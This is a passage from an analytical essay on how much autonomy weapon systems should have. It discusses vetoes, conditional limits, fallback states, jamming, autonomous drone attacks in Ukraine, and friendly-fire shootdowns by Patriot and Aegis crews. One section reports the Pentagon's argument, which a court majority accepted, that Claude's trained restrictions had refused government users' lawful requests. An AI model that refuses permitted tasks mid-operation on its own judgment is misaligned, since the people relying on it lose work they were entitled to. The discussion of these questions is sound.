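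Whether holding fire or letting the machine decide makes fewer mistakes depends on how many of the unanswered requests concern real threats. Suppose the machine correctly classifies 70% of hostile radar tracks and 70% of harmless ones. In peacetime, perhaps 5 of every 100 unidentified tracks are hostile. Holding fire is then right for about 95 of them, while the machine is right for about 70 and fires at 28 or 29 harmless ones. In a heavy raid, 90 of the 100 might be hostile. Holding fire is then right for only 10, while the machine is still right for 70.

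This count gives a missed missile and a downed airliner the same weight. Scerri and colleagues' measure of quality includes the harm done by a wrong decision, so a designer could give the airliner more weight. But somebody would have to choose that weight in advance, and a captain in a crowded strait might choose differently from one expecting an attack.

The formula also models an operator's failure to answer as random. In practice, an operator may not answer because the picture on the screen is confusing, which is a reason to hold fire, or because a missile has just hit the control room, which may be a reason to shoot. An enemy can also prevent an answer by jamming the link, and if the weapon then decides for itself, the enemy has in effect raised the weapon's autonomy level.

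Amoroso and Tamburrini draw a similar distinction between defence under attack and other uses, on legal and ethical grounds, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They propose that a human should normally choose the targets. For defending sites or vehicles with people in them, they would accept a weapon that acts unless a person vetoes it, such as the Phalanx. They reject weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement after activation. A rule that lets the machine decide after a deadline would often take effect in the situation they want to forbid. It resembles supervision with a veto, but when an operator hasn't answered, quite possibly nobody is supervising.

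Better machines would only partly answer the objection from Amoroso and Tamburrini, who want human control to catch errors, but also to ensure that someone is accountable and that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. Once the machine's quality reaches 0.95, the arithmetic no longer favors the operator, but in their view a person would still have to decide.

### Rank, second opinions and locks

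On an Aegis ship, the captain can raise the level alone, although no missile launches until someone also turns the key. Reserving this power for a senior officer makes responsibility clearer, but it takes time. In the earlier raid by slower missiles, the last useful launch came at about 70 seconds. If the watch officer needs 40 seconds to reach and brief the captain, 30 seconds remain. In that time, the computer can launch against all eight missiles, but a sailor who needs 12 seconds to approve each shot can release only two. A captain can avoid the delay by authorising the watch officer in advance to raise the level only during a missile attack.

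Lowering the level should usually be easier than raising it. A crew that lowers it by mistake may miss a shot, but that is usually less serious than firing one that can't be undone because the level was raised by mistake. The exception is during a raid, when switching the whole ship to manual could let several missiles through. One solution is to let any operator stop a single engagement, but let only the officer in charge lower the level for the whole system. Letting more people stop an engagement is still of little use if they don't notice the problem, as the USS Gettysburg incident suggests, in which five minutes passed without a cease-fire order.

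The same asymmetry could apply to machines, so that a weapon could return control to people but never take it from them. Governments are discussing a related rule that would bar weapons from altering their own mission parameters. Returning control also carries risk, because people often perform poorly just after a sudden handover.

A two-person rule, which nuclear forces use to prevent one person from launching a weapon alone, could also apply to raising the level. If each person wrongly agrees 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 400 cases. If both read the same misleading display, the figure could be closer to once in 20. The rule also adds delay. If each reply takes 10 seconds on average and arrives at random, waiting for both takes 15 seconds on average, so the rule is better suited to raising the level before an attack than to approving individual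 shots during one.

A crew can also lock the level before launch. Users of Electric Elves, a civilian system, could set a similar lock by forbidding their software assistants from acting alone in certain situations, such as the last five minutes before a meeting. The software then excluded every plan that broke the ban, as well as earlier steps that could lead to a situation in which the user had forbidden every available action. A loitering munition with a similar lock on unapproved attacks would have to avoid starting a dive it could not break off if approval never came.

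Such a lock protects against a hurried operator and an intruder on the data link, but a crew that has chosen the wrong level can't correct it. A lock that lets the crew lower the level after launch but not raise it avoids most of this problem. However, a drone locked to require approval is still useless if it loses contact with its crew.

### Orders given in advance

Some writers think people can make the important decisions before the operation and remain responsible for what follows. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for weapons, modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Devitt is concerned with systems that act too fast for people to follow, too slowly for people to keep concentrating, or in numbers too large for anyone to watch them all.

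Under Devitt's proposal, commanders would first work with a system during its development and in exercises and simulations. A simulator could slow down a fast system so that people could examine each decision, or speed up an undersea vehicle that does little for weeks. The commanders would then record in a directive what they authorise the system to do and who is responsible for it. After an incident, investigators could compare the system's behaviour with the directive. Devitt does not settle what the directive should permit or prohibit, or whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough for it to work.

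The medical comparison has two weaknesses. Patients who write a directive accept risks to themselves, but a commander's directive puts other people at risk, including civilians who never agreed to it. Also, a doctor who reads a patient's directive can judge whether the patient foresaw the present situation, while a weapon can only check the conditions it can measure. Aegis doctrine statements have the same limitation, but a crew is usually there to notice when they don't fit the situation.

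Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross argues that people must be able to supervise autonomous weapons and to intervene and deactivate them in time. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider control only at the planning stage too permissive, because it does little to address targets that appear after launch and is especially dangerous among civilians. A directive would be easier to defend for a sensor in the deep ocean than for a munition searching a town, because the people writing it could foresee far more of what might happen in the ocean.

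In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue that "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and an operator who manages every detail. They would replace it with a version of mission command, in which leaders state their intent, the outcome they want and the risk they will accept, and let subordinates decide how to achieve that outcome. A machine under mission command could presumably choose some of its own autonomy levels within those limits.

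Mission command relies on trust and shared understanding between people. A lieutenant can question an order, recognise when it no longer serves its purpose, and face a court martial for abusing the freedom the order gave. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" on whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. Their proposal is a good description of how officers already delegate, but it uses "control" loosely if the commander can't predict what the machine will do with its freedom. A commander can be formally responsible for an attack without having had any real influence over it.

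### A supplier tries to cap the level

A company that supplies software can also try to limit the level of autonomy, even if a commander would allow a higher one. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, did this in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. It had relaxed its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans.

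Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept such a term by 27 February. The company refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

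According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, or, in the terms of the worked example, that the machine's decision quality was still too low. It also opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights and said the Pentagon was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

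In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority at the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the Pentagon's argument that it couldn't depend on software that might refuse a lawful task in the middle of an operation. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from carrying out government users' requests. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation already under way.

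The Pentagon's argument is stronger against restrictions trained into the model than against those in the contract. A commander can read a contract before an operation and plan around it, but may discover a trained refusal only when the model refuses. But the disagreement over the overseas operation shows that people can also interpret a contract differently when it matters most. A supplier that wants to cap the level of autonomy without surprising its customer would need a limit as clear as the switch on a Phalanx, and the term "lethal autonomous warfare" is much vaguer.

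The courts have split, partly because Hegseth acted under two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation, but her order still let the Pentagon stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the history of the law concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

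Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it, because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

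Whatever the court decides, the Pentagon has largely stopped depending on Claude. Its chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, Constantin reports. Anthropic could limit the Pentagon's use of Claude but not of the models that replaced it. A presidential memorandum in June also required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on.

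## How can autonomy be tied to conditions?

People can also limit a high autonomy level in advance, so that a weapon's permission to act alone ends when circumstances change. This is conditional autonomy, a rule of the form "the weapon may engage without approval only while conditions 1 to *n* all hold". An Aegis doctrine statement is one example. In an invented one, a drone that carries four missiles and hunts rocket launchers may attack without approval only while:

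1. it is inside a circle of 10 square kilometres;
2. less than two hours have passed since a person activated it;
3. the object matches the profile of a rocket launcher;
4. it has attacked fewer than two objects;
5. someone has fired rockets from the area in the past ten minutes;
6. it detects no civilian vehicle within 200 metres of the object;
7. a supervisor has a working link to it, with a delay of less than one second.

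All seven conditions must hold before the drone can attack, so each added condition prevents some valid attacks as well as some wrong ones. If the drone recognises each condition 95% of the time when it holds, and its errors are independent, it will recognise all seven only about 70% of the time when they all hold (0.95⁷). A commander who loses three in ten valid attacks this way may start switching conditions off.

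### What the machine can check

A drone can check the time with its own clock and the number of attacks with a simple counter, and an enemy can't easily interfere with either. A cap on attacks doesn't prevent the first mistake, but it limits how many can follow. A single-use munition has a built-in cap of one attack.

An area limit is harder, because the drone has to know where it is. People can avoid this problem by fixing a weapon in place or steering it by remote control, so that only the firing is autonomous. A target profile can use heat, weight, speed, radio emissions or a camera image. It protects civilians only to the extent that they don't own things that match it, so it protects them better when the target is an air-defence radar, which few civilians own, than when it is a truck.

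Permission to fire can also depend on whether a system has been attacked. *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 paper from CNAS, a Washington research institute, describes a "shoot-second" rule, under which autonomous systems fire only if they have been fired at. If every country adopted the rule and every machine applied it correctly, no autonomous system would start a fight. But a system could mistake a warning shot, a collision or a sensor fault for an attack, and two systems could then exchange fire while each appeared to be following the rule.

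The most important condition is whether civilians are present, which is also the hardest for a machine to check. A camera may detect a person, but that person's legal protection can depend on what he or she is doing. People mostly deal with this before launch, by choosing an empty area or clearing an occupied one.

A designer can let a weapon act alone only while its radio link works, so that a supervisor can still stop it from making a mistake, or only after the link is lost, so that jamming doesn't disable it. Even a working link can have a delay of milliseconds to minutes, and a veto that takes a minute to arrive can't stop a dive that lasts ten seconds.

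### The SIPRI and ICRC scheme

As with the Harpy, the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, where or when. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sort the ways of reducing this uncertainty into three groups:

- Controls on the weapon's parameters limit the type of target, the area, the time and the effects of the munitions, and specify what the weapon does if something goes wrong.
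- Controls on the environment keep civilians and their property away, for example with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings.
- Controls through human–machine interaction let trained people supervise the weapon, veto an attack or switch the weapon off.

Most of the drone's seven conditions limit its parameters. The link condition supports supervision, and the condition on civilian vehicles is much more reliable if people have also closed the roads.

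Boulanin and colleagues argue that users need a combination of these controls. A weapon aimed at people is likely to need supervision or direct control in all circumstances, because a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded becomes protected at that moment. They accept that a weapon aimed at objects might not need supervision in some narrow circumstances, if the other controls make its user reasonably certain that it won't endanger protected people or property. At a workshop in Stockholm in 2019, experts considered fictional weapons on land, at sea and in the air, and no single combination of controls suited every weapon.

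The scheme doesn't set a threshold for "reasonably certain", so two commanders could reach different conclusions about the same drone. It is more useful for comparing options, since a unit that gives up supervision has to compensate with a smaller area, a shorter time, a narrower target profile or an emptier place.

Supervision also takes many people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, in which the number of people needed equals the number of vehicles, plus the number of payloads on them, plus one safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people. A force that buys drones to use fewer people is unlikely to supply that many, and will probably rely instead on limits it can set before launch.

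### How area and time add up

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much risk an area limit and a time limit leave:

Expected wrongful engagements = density of look-alikes × area × hours × chance of error

The density is the number of objects resembling the target that appear per square kilometre per hour. Suppose it is 0.02, or one such object an hour in every 50 square kilometres. A weapon that searches 10 square kilometres for two hours would then meet 0.4 look-alikes on average. If it mistakes one in 20 of them for a target, the result is:

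0.02 × 10 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.02

A result of 0.02 means one wrongful attack in every 50 missions. Doubling the search time doubles the result to 0.04, but doubling the radius of the circle quadruples the area and raises the result to 0.08. Halving the radius lowers the result as much as cutting the error rate from 5% to 1.25%, without better software. The LOCAAS munition, which the Pentagon never fielded, could search about 160 square kilometres. For that area, the formula gives 0.32 with the other figures unchanged.

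The density of vehicles resembling the target is the least certain number, because it is an average estimated before the mission. If families start leaving a town along a road inside the circle, it might rise from 0.02 to 2. The expected number of wrongful attacks per mission would then also rise from 0.02 to 2, unless a cap on attacks stops the weapon first.

The formula also counts each object only once, but a longer search increases the risk even when nothing new enters the area. A drone that circles for two hours may pass the same parked tractor ten times. If each look carried an independent 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 40%. The looks are not independent, because software that recognises the tractor correctly on one pass will probably do so on the next, so the true figure lies between 5% and 40%.

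### How conditions fail

A condition protects people only if the weapon can detect when it stops being true. For example, an enemy can jam the satellite navigation a drone uses to find its position, or spoof it by sending false signals that produce a wrong position. The 10-square-kilometre circle has a radius of about 1.8 km. If spoofing shifts a drone's calculated position by 3.6 km, the drone could stay within its programmed limits by its own calculation while searching ground that nobody had approved.

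According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), some Ukrainian long-range drones navigate by camera, comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images. Radio spoofing doesn't affect this method, but fog, snow or recent destruction could make the ground harder to match. A drone that used both cameras and satellite navigation could treat a large disagreement between them as a failed condition.

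A target profile can also be accurate and still cover civilian objects. If enemy soldiers use a certain model of pickup truck, a profile for that model will also match a farmer's truck. Better recognition doesn't help, because the software has identified the model correctly. Boulanin and colleagues consider such profiles a particular concern unless users can reliably keep every civilian object of that type out of the area. Users can also load a no-strike list of mapped schools and hospitals, but it won't include a school that moved into a cellar last week.

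Other conditions are true at launch and become false later. A tank crew may abandon its tank and surrender, or an ambulance may stop beside it. If the weapon can't detect the change, only a person with a working link to it can apply the limit, and a person watching several weapons may not notice in time.

### What the weapon does when a condition fails

A weapon with rules about when it may attack also needs a fallback state, which determines what it does the rest of the time. Boulanin and colleagues mention stopping, self-destructing and returning to a set area as fallbacks that users could configure before launch and that would start when the weapon left its limits or malfunctioned. A weapon might also loiter or continue its attack, and each choice is dangerous in different circumstances.

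| Fallback state | Works best when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The weapon can still navigate and its own side expects it | Jamming has disrupted its navigation, or friendly air defences mistake it for an attacker |
| Loiter | The problem is likely to be brief | It remains armed over people, or runs out of fuel above a town |
| Disarm | Civilians are close to the target | It was protecting a crew under attack, or it lands intact where someone may pick it up |
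| Self-destruct | It is over open water or empty land | People are underneath, or it is attached to a crewed ship or vehicle |
| Continue | A person has already chosen the target and the attack is nearly over | Nobody has chosen the target, or something has changed beside it |

The best response to a failed condition depends on which condition failed and where the weapon is. A drone that reaches its time limit over a lake could destroy itself, whereas one that loses contact might circle for 60 seconds, then fly home, and disarm if it can't navigate. The drone should lose its permission to attack while it circles. Otherwise it spends more time searching without supervision, which raises the expected number of wrongful attacks.

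Some mines have long used timed self-destruction or deactivation, which works without any outside signal. Other fallbacks are less dependable because the weapon has to detect a problem before it can react. For example, a drone designed to fly home when it leaves its permitted area won't do so if a spoofed signal makes it calculate that it is still inside.

An enemy who learns the fallback state can also exploit it. If a drone returns whenever it loses contact, a jammer can turn back a whole attack, and if it destroys itself, a jammer can bring it down. This pushes designers to choose "continue", even though it is the only one of the five fallback states that still ends in an attack.

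### Losing the link

Loss of contact is the hardest condition to handle, because the unit most wants the weapon to operate on its own just when the supervisor can no longer stop an attack. Jamming in Ukraine has pushed designers to raise the autonomy level when the link fails, although a cautious designer would lower it.

The usual method is terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through the last part of an attack after a pilot has marked the target. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russian forces intercepted from a small Ukrainian attack drone, which locked on to a target and carried on after losing its signal. The newsletter Trench Art dates the large-scale use of such software to 2025 for short-range quadcopters and 2026 for longer-range winged drones. Pavlov and Hunder report in *Ukrainian Drones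 Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* that Ukraine has introduced dozens of these systems, some of them in thousands of drones. People in the industry said the software often still needs improvement and works better in some battlefield conditions than in others.

Most of these drones don't choose their own targets. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. In March 2026, KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* still described military AI there as mainly "human-in-the-loop". Ukraine's stated policy is that a person must decide on every strike.

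It can be hard to tell whether the operator or the software chose the target. Mex, who described one guidance system to Pavlov and Hunder, said its makers had trained it on motorcycles, cars and other objects. If he set a point "2-3 kilometres away from the car during approach", the drone would adjust to the car. If he had seen that car and marked it roughly, he chose the target and the software corrected his aim. But if the drone would have adjusted to any car near the point, the software made the final choice, from among objects that civilians also use.

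How much autonomy a condition such as "continue if the link fails" gives a drone also depends on when the link fails. A drone flying at 100 km/h that loses contact 500 metres from a marked vehicle flies alone for 18 seconds. In that time someone could approach the vehicle, or the lock could jump to the vehicle next to it, but most of what the pilot saw will still be true. If the same drone loses contact 10 km away, it flies alone for six minutes and may not have a marked target at all. The condition would allow both flights, although the drone has far more autonomy in the second.

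A narrower rule could let the drone continue only if a person had marked the target before the link failed, the software had tracked it without a break, and no more than 20 seconds had passed. Otherwise the drone would disarm. Suppose jamming cuts off 60 of every 100 drones, 30 before the pilot has marked a target and 30 in the last 20 seconds of the attack. A rule that every jammed drone must abandon its attack would stop all 60, while the narrower rule would stop only 30. Letting the software choose targets might recover some of those 30 attacks, but at a much greater risk to anyone nearby.

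This compromise gets weaker as jamming reaches further, because more pilots lose contact before they can mark a target. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, international lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that once a drone is jammed, only what people entered before launch matters for liability, and that human control over such missions is an illusion. This argument is too strong for a drone with 18 seconds to fly towards a vehicle its pilot picked, but much closer to the truth for a drone that carries only a description of its target, since nobody can then judge the particular object or call off the attack.

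### Two attacks in Ukraine

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a test with even fewer limits. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported that the drones were set to destroy anything in a given area and that the test took place about two years earlier. Kokhanovskyy said ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar before switching on what he called "Terminator mode", in which onboard software identified and attacked targets with no link to an operator, according to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI powered Terminator drones made first killings without human control*. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* adds that people later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had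 hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The chosen area was the main limit on these drones. They could make at most ten attacks and fly only as long as their batteries lasted, but Kokhanovskyy mentioned no target profile that would have spared anyone: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." In the exposure formula, a weapon that attacks everything has an error rate of 100% for any protected person it finds, 20 times the 5% in the example. Safety therefore depended on the planners being right that only Russian soldiers were in the area. They may well have been right that no civilians were so close to the front, but they couldn't rule out a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender. Under the SIPRI and ICRC scheme, a weapon used against people would need supervision as well as an area limit.

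The evidence for the test is thin. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that it rests on a claim by Kokhanovskyy that Kyiv hasn't confirmed, and that drones without a data link may leave few logs or videos. The account also doesn't cover what happened to most of the ten drones. They may have missed, hit the same targets or struck things that nobody could identify afterwards.

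On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians, reports Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), drawing on The New York Times. The Ukrainian military and its investigators believe that AI picked the final target. In the wreckage they found an Nvidia computer module with unencrypted object-recognition software, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026). Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station and that it flew without a link to its operators. Rosenquist's *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation* (2026) gives a similar account, in which people sent the drone towards the area and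 the software selected the object.

These findings come from one side in the war, but they rest on physical evidence, which the Bakhmut claim lacks. The recovered software is better evidence of what the drone could do than of what it did on that flight, though the lack of a link to an operator makes a last-minute human choice unlikely. The drone had a narrower target profile than the ones near Bakhmut, but it was more dangerous to civilians because its operators sent it into a city. The profile couldn't prevent these deaths because the drone hit a building on the way. To reduce that risk, the operators would have needed to limit its route and where it could crash.

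Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) reported in November that weapons that select their own targets were not yet in widespread use, although analysts had noted that Russia had deployed them in Ukraine and the United States had used them in attacks on Iran. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, thinks AI may take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

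### Areas that states agree to close

A unit sets its own area limits, but governments could also agree not to send autonomous systems to certain places. CNAS proposes this as a confidence-building measure, a step states take to lower the risk of unintended war. The places might include a demilitarised zone, an airliner route, waters that two countries both claim, or another country's exclusive economic zone, the sea where it controls fishing and mining. An autonomous boat there could follow its program exactly and still turn a minor encounter into a crisis, because it can't balance the aims in a broad instruction such as "defend our claims, but don't start a war".

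Areas closed to drones are hardest to agree on in waters that two governments both claim, which is also where their navies are most likely to clash. Either government may fear that keeping its drones out would look like giving up its claim. A third country that sends ships through to assert freedom of navigation would have the same worry. CNAS therefore expects closed areas to work best where the parties have already agreed that a region is in dispute, even if they disagree about who owns it, and set up arrangements to keep their forces apart. The Korean demilitarised zone fits that description, since the 1953 armistice made it a buffer between the two armies.

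The agreement might be easier to sign if it stated that it affects nobody's territorial claim. The parties would also have to decide whether to exclude certain machines or only certain modes of operation. A ban on every system capable of autonomous fire would keep out any warship with a Phalanx, which few navies would accept. A ban on using the automatic mode would allow the ship in, but other countries can't see which mode is on. A ban on armed vessels and aircraft without crews would be easier to observe and would still allow crewed warships with a Phalanx, though it would also exclude drones whose pilots approve every shot. Under any of these bans, the parties would need a procedure for drones that stray into the closed area, because an enemy could lead one there by spoofing its position.

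## What goes wrong when the level changes or is misread?

A crew can be wrong about what aircraft is on its screen, what mode its weapon is in, or whether its equipment works. American Patriot crews made the first two mistakes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the crew. They sent an electronic IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge, got no reply and fired. The missile killed both airmen.

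The inquiry summary, the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), lists many causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a normal descent to land met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit didn't show. The battery could have challenged the aircraft with a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and saw little of the wider air picture. The summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that it was firing automatically.

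The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the rules of engagement allowed the shot.

According to the summary, the crew launched the missile, which suggests the semi-automatic mode, in which nothing fires until a person acts. The summary doesn't name the mode, though, and in *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns. Whichever mode it was, the crew had time to question the computer's label but accepted it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it properly.

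After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, near Karbala, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", and the first available launcher fired. By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries below him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles.

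There was no ballistic missile. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the target's expected position and detected an American F/A-18 returning to its carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, saw the launch and tried to turn away, but died within seconds.

US Central Command's account differs a little from Hawley's. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account that two batteries and the command centre each took the jet for an incoming missile, and that each site's report made the others more confident. The newspaper adds that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But the passage quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* says that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that staff broke the procedures for doing so, which fits Hawley's version better. Central Command's summary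 also does not explain how a plane could look like a much faster missile. Interference would account for this.

The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two crews with the same kind of radar and software can make the same mistake.

An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. Central Command ultimately disciplined nobody. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot who believed a Patriot radar had targeted him fired at the battery and damaged the radar, without hurting anyone.

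### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, considered Patriot a substantial success against Iraqi missiles but found three failings behind the friendly-fire incidents. The IFF system worked badly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operation was also largely automatic, which was unsuitable with so many friendly aircraft in the sky.

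Even a very low error rate could have led to shootdowns. About 60 Patriot units were in the region while the coalition flew 41,000 missions. If every unit had tracked every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters, and one fatal error per million would have caused two or three shootdowns. The true number of encounters was lower, but the board also put it in the millions.

The error rate that matters to a crew about to fire is the share of engagements that are mistakes. In an earlier study, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistakes. Because real targets are so rare, a computer can be right about almost every aircraft it tracks and still be wrong in nearly one in five launches.

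Hawley traces the mistakes back to years before the war. When Patriot entered service in the 1980s, the Army told crews not to use its automatic mode, whose logic came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and its apparent success led the Army to trust it. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training courses never properly covered this. The Army also put inexperienced soldiers in key posts and trained them in what its own board of inquiry called "rote drills". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let officers' skill at tracking other air traffic deteriorate.

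The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley agrees that crews need better training, but doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automatic system at all. General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley considers an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice, whichever mode is selected. He still wants a highly automatic mode for mass attacks by ballistic missiles, when people would be overwhelmed.

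After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and they didn't launch again during the war. The rule protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission, and the rule went untested only because Iraq fired no more of these missiles.

### Human decisions that went wrong

The crew of the USS Vincennes had far more control over firing in 1988 and made a worse mistake. On 3 July the cruiser was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that fighters also used. Within seven minutes Captain William Rogers had ordered two missiles fired at the airliner.

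*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, reconstructs the errors made before Iran Air Flight 655 was shot down. An operator picked up a military IFF signal, probably from a fighter on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) suggests that the operator, who had to move the range setting by hand to follow an aircraft, had left it on the airfield. A sailor looked for the flight in the timetable but missed it, partly because of the flight's delay and a difference in time zones.

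Rogers then asked about the contact by its track number, 4474. By then the computer had merged the airliner's track with one from another ship, under the number 4131, and had given 4474 to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. The crew answered that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet, but the cruiser's own radar showed the airliner climbing.

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended Rogers in his endorsement of the investigation. He called the misread altitude the most puzzling mistake, but doubted that it was decisive, because a plane at that height could still have attacked and Rogers had less than five minutes. Evidence from the frigate USS Sides gives good reason to question this. Its captain, David Carlson, saw the same aircraft climbing steadily without any of a fighter's radar emissions, and judged it to be an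 airliner. He didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its more advanced radar gave it a better picture, which is one reason the information needed to avoid the shot went unused.

A similar failure happened 36 years later on the USS Gettysburg, the cruiser that shot down an American fighter in the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF equipment had failed several times during the voyage, and that the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group. *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the crew had labelled both fighters "unknown" rather than "friendly". The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent", which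 was a harsher judgment than Rogers received.

Requiring a human decision therefore didn't prevent either mistake. It gives a person the chance to catch an error, but that person may have made the error or may be relying on someone who did. More recent cases don't yet help compare the modes. According to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026), Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and an American aircraft shot down an F-16 on 4 December, but the military hasn't disclosed how much of the targeting was automatic.

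### Mode confusion and monitoring

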